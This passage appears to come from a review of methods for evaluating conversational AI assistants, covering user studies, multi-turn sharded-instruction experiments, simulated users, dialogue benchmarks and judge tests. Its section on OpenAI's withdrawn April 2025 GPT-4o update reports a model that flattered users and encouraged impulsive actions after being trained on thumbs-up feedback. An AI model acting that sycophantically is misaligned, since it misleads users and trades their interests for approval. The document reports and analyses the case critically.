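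One reason is that people rarely ask a question the way a benchmark does. In only 34% of conversations did the user more or less copy the question, get an answer and submit it. GPT-4o answered some questions correctly all 50 times on its own, yet more than 300 conversations about them ended in a wrong answer. In 36% of those, the model had given the right answer and the user submitted something else. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% a wrong one. Users had often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out information that a maths problem needed. (These percentages come from GPT-4o, which classified the conversations, so they may contain a judge's errors.)

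Users also corrected the models' mistakes, especially Llama's. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%.

The chatbots were still useful. Among people who tried a question first, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to spoil 10% of their right ones. At those rates, someone who gets 60% right alone would reach

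0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.54 = 76%

It is unclear how much of the lost accuracy is due to the assistant. A good assistant that receives half a maths problem should ask for the other half. But some participants may not have bothered to reply, since the question was not their own and a correct answer earned ten cents. Both models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

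Bean and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a randomized study of medical decisions, later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave members of the public descriptions of medical situations and assigned them to use either a chatbot or any source they liked. The chatbot users were no better than the others at identifying the condition or deciding what to do, although the same models identified conditions well on their own. Neither medical knowledge tests nor simulated patients predicted this result. It is more worrying for a developer than the ChatBench result, because the chatbots in ChatBench did help their users.

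### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, isolated one difficulty of real conversations, which is that users reveal what they want gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces that they call shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. The antibiotics request might become four messages:

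- Why don't antibiotics cure colds?
- It's for a ten-year-old.
- I need exactly three bullet points.
- Please don't name any drug.

A small model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the user. It chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next, reworded it to fit the conversation, and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested assistant wasn't told that more details were coming. The six tasks were writing code, querying a database, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each format.

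On average, models scored 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it whole. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces came as a list in a single message. Scores fell even though an assistant often had several chances to answer, since the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer.

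To find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent, the researchers compared the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose an assistant's average score falls from 90 to 60. If its scores used to range from 85 to 95 and now range from 55 to 65, it has lost aptitude but is as consistent as before. If they now range from 25 to 95, its best work is as good as before, but a user can't rely on getting it. The experiment's results mostly fit the second pattern, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability rising by 112%.

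These figures need some care because four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. An assistant that succeeds in four runs out of ten, or even two, has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so it counts as having perfect aptitude and no reliability. The split between aptitude and reliability does show that failures were scattered across repeated runs instead of falling mainly on instructions that a model could never handle, so a user may succeed by starting again.

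Laban and colleagues attribute this to assistants answering too soon. They guess the missing details, write a full solution, and then rely on it even when later messages contradict the guesses. In the antibiotics example, an assistant might answer the first message with four paragraphs about penicillin and spend the rest of the conversation revising them. The models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

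Repeating the user's messages helped only partly. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

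In the fourth row, the last message contained everything the assistant needed. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it got the same list at the start, so its own earlier replies probably hurt its performance.

How much performance drops over a conversation depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no real drop when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones. Scores on MT-Bench's second turns may overstate how well an assistant handles conversation, because many of those turns set a new task instead of changing the old one.

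### Retests on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy in such conversations, though apparently less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%, compared with 39% in the original tests. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new drop as relative to accuracy with the pieces listed in one message, while the original 39% was relative to accuracy with the whole instruction. Measured against the list, the original drop would have been about 36%.

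Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a separate test with 627 split instructions. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost when the pieces arrived one at a time:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o lost about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' experiment but did much better in the new test. Because the model was the same, part of any apparent progress between the two studies comes from the set-up. Within the new test, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole instructions but not the smallest loss. The main results come from single runs at temperature 0, so they can't separate aptitude from unreliability.

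Li and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's earlier replies contribute to its failures. They took existing conversations, replaced every reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for tool calls and fell by 13 for code, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. Averaged over all tasks and models, the gain was under three points. Some conversations would also have changed without any editing, because the model answered again. The model's earlier replies therefore contribute to failures on some tasks, but removing them doesn't help on every task.

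Training may work better. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to respond to an instruction split across turns as they would to the whole instruction, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is that models misread the user's intent, not that they lack capability. This is compatible with Laban and colleagues' finding that aptitude falls only a little.

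For someone choosing an assistant, the ranking matters more than the size of the drop. *SCB* (2026), a test of voice assistants, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's audio version was the most accurate on whole instructions, at 85%, but scored 55% when the details came one at a time. GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70% on whole instructions to 77% when the details came one at a time, the best score among commercial systems in that condition. It scored 82% when it received all the separate details at once, so whether conversation helped or hurt it depends on the baseline.

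### Simulated users

With a simulated user, researchers can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their simulated conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the other automatic parts in fewer than 5%. This confirms that the simulator followed its instructions, but not that people behave the same way, and the researchers say that their conversations don't represent natural ones.

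The differences between simulated and real users could bias the results in either direction. The simulated user starts with a complete instruction, eventually reveals all of it, and never changes it or gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore believe that real conversations go worse. On the other hand, few people reveal what they want one detail at a time, and a person can point out a mistake or start again. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already became unreliable when the instruction came in two pieces, so the number of pieces is probably not the main issue. None of this shows how much performance drops in conversations with real users.

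ChatBench provides a direct comparison with people. Chang and colleagues built a simulator from GPT-4o, gave it the same questions as their participants, and had it talk to the same two chatbots. They then trained a second version on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested both on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted, question by question, the accuracy of people using each chatbot:

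| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot alone, free answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, prompted | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user from earlier work, prompted | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The prompted simulators were little or no better than leaving out the user. Chang and colleagues' untrained version predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions, mainly because it didn't make human mistakes. A simulator that always copies out the whole problem can't be used to test what happens when a person forgets to include part of it.

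Training the simulator helped, but only a little for Llama, where the chatbot's free answers already gave 0.61. It also required thousands of conversations with people, and the test questions came from the same subjects and the same kind of participant as in training. The simulator may therefore not predict how, for example, parents ask about antibiotics. It might still save money for a developer who studies people once and then wants to test many versions of an assistant on similar tasks.

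### Measures built for dialogue

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests particular conversational skills, drawing on conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk. If someone asks a question, gets an answer and says "Got it", the natural reply is a short acknowledgement such as "Glad to help". Explaining the answer again would be wrong, even if the explanation were accurate.

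The benchmark has 720 short transcripts covering 14 patterns, including corrections, requests to repeat something, and attempts to end a topic. The tested model writes the next turn. An LM judge labels the kind of action in that turn, and fixed rules determine whether the action is acceptable. The judge's pass-or-fail results agreed closely with a human annotator's (kappa 0.90), but there was only one annotator.

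Seven models, most of them small, nearly always answered ordinary questions appropriately but did much worse when they should have said less. When asked to repeat themselves, they did so only 21% of the time, and most failures were paraphrases. When a user signalled that a topic was finished, they responded suitably 75% of the time and otherwise mostly kept explaining. Model size did not reliably predict performance. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model tied for first on basic patterns with 91% but came last on complex requests with 62%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85% and 76% respectively.

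Some of the standards suit speech better than typing. Someone who types "What did you say?" can still see the previous message and may well want it reworded. The scoring also does not account for content, so a reply that says bacteria cause colds would pass as an answer to a question.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, which uses human ratings on a much larger scale. Professional writers produced 800 conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or fixing a printer. Models then read each conversation up to some point and wrote the next turn. Five people rated how similar each model's turn was to the writer's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation. The abstract gives a total of more than 36,000 annotations of single turns, while the body of the paper gives 30,715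 sets of five, or about 153,600 labels.

LM judges predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 for content and 0.15 to 0.35 for style. A simple measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58 and 0.41. But the annotators were rating similarity, which gave this measure an advantage over the main judges, which the paper describes as reference-free. Judges that received the annotators' instructions did even worse. A reply can also differ from the writer's and be just as good. In one example, a user asks how to check which printer is the default. The writer answers in two sentences, while the model gives fuller directions and then suggests more steps. An annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it the lowest mark for style.

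Ratings of whether a turn was reasonable, the closest measure of quality, barely differed between the models. Human raters agreed only moderately with each other, with an average kappa of 0.33. When all five raters gave the same label, the judge's yes-or-no verdict matched it 93% of the time, compared with about 76% when only two of the five agreed.

Subasic and colleagues also trained formulas that combine the judges with the similarity measures. The best formula on UPHELD reached correlations of 0.63 for content and 0.61 for style, but it did far worse on conversations from two other sources, with a style correlation of 0.04 on one of them. Another formula was slightly weaker on UPHELD but performed well on both other sources. Developers should therefore test such a formula on conversations unlike those it was trained on.

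A more basic limit of UPHELD as a test of conversation is that models never have to recover from their own mistakes, because a skilled writer supplied all the earlier replies in each transcript they continue. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, models had the most trouble recovering from such mistakes.

### Judging whole conversations

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether LM judges can find a fault in a longer conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one turn. The seven kinds of flaw include forgetting an earlier instruction, contradicting an earlier answer, and failing to ask what an ambiguous question means. The other conversation contains a similar challenge that the assistant handles well, so a judge can't find the flaw just by looking for a tricky question.

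A judge gets credit only if it names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. In a pair of five-turn conversations, a random guess would get all three right one time in 70. This scoring is stricter than in the tests of single answers, where a judge can get credit for picking the better answer even if its reason is bad.

Of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with a rating of 1959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. With this gap, Gemini would be right about 63% of the time on a pair that GPT-5.5 would get right half the time. The smallest judge, gpt-oss-20b, had a rating of 762. Weak judges tended to label every flaw as evasion. Four rewritten prompts failed to bring Claude Opus 4.7 up to the level of the older Opus 4.6.

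GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges partly because it wrote the test conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. Gemini came first both times, so its lead is more convincing.

The way the researchers cleaned the test may make judges as a group look better than they are. They removed every pair on which all the judges gave the same verdict, and then the hardest 5% of the rest. This was reasonable, because when they checked 120 pairs by hand, they found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, mostly among the hardest pairs. But the same cleaning would also remove flaws that every judge misses, and such shared blind spots are common when judges grade single answers. The conversations are also entirely synthetic, so the ratings measure how well judges find planted flaws, which may not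 be the ones that annoy people most.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. The results, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more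 concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

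OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers. This is a more serious form of the problem with anonymous votes, because people's approval helped to shape the model as well as rank it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of the company's first statement, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The system message launched with the update may also have contributed, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who said it had unintended effects.

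Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before release
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

This one case is enough to show that good automatic results and a favourable user trial do not guarantee that an assistant behaves well, even at a company with ample resources for testing. It also suggests that asking users is not enough, since users in the trial liked the faulty version.

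The case can't show how often this happens, or that hands-on testers are generally more reliable than scores. Testers may have felt uneasy about many updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how many. OpenAI also wrote the account itself, within a week of withdrawing the update, and didn't include the test results. The case isn't evidence against LM judges or knowledge tests in particular, because the main gap was that no release test covered sycophancy, and an LM judge given a suitable question might have detected it.

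### Cost, speed and repeatability

These methods differ greatly in cost. ChatBench's 650 participants received $3,250 in base pay for about 5,850 conversations with a chatbot, or 56 cents per conversation before bonuses and fees. Laban and colleagues estimate that their more than 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000, or at most 2.5 cents each. In RankJudge, comparing two conversations cost 0.23 cents with the open model Gemma 4 31B and more than ten times as much with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

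Small improvements are especially expensive to detect in studies with people. If users get 70% of answers right with the old version of an assistant and 72% with the new one, a developer needs about 8,200 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ChatBench's rate, the two groups would cost roughly $9,000 in base pay. The actual cost would be higher because nine conversations with one person are less informative than nine with different people, so the developer would need more of them. A company with millions of users can run a trial on its own product without paying participants, as OpenAI did, but it usually learns only what people liked, not whether they got the right answer.

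User studies are also slower than simulated ones, which can start as soon as the new version of the assistant is ready. Chang and colleagues ran two pilots, with 100 and 60 workers, before their main study, and had to find ways to discourage participants from cheating with other tools.

Simulations are easier to repeat than studies with people, but their results still vary. Even when Laban and colleagues set both the assistant and the simulated user to temperature 0, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was about 30 points, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation. Results from studies with people also vary for other reasons, such as who signs up and how experienced they are with chatbots.

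Chang and colleagues have published recorded conversations between people and assistants, which developers can use to train a simulator or check a judge without paying people to hold new ones. However, developers can't simply replay these conversations to test a new assistant. If the new assistant asks a parent how old their child is, the next recorded message will still be a reply to whatever the old assistant said.
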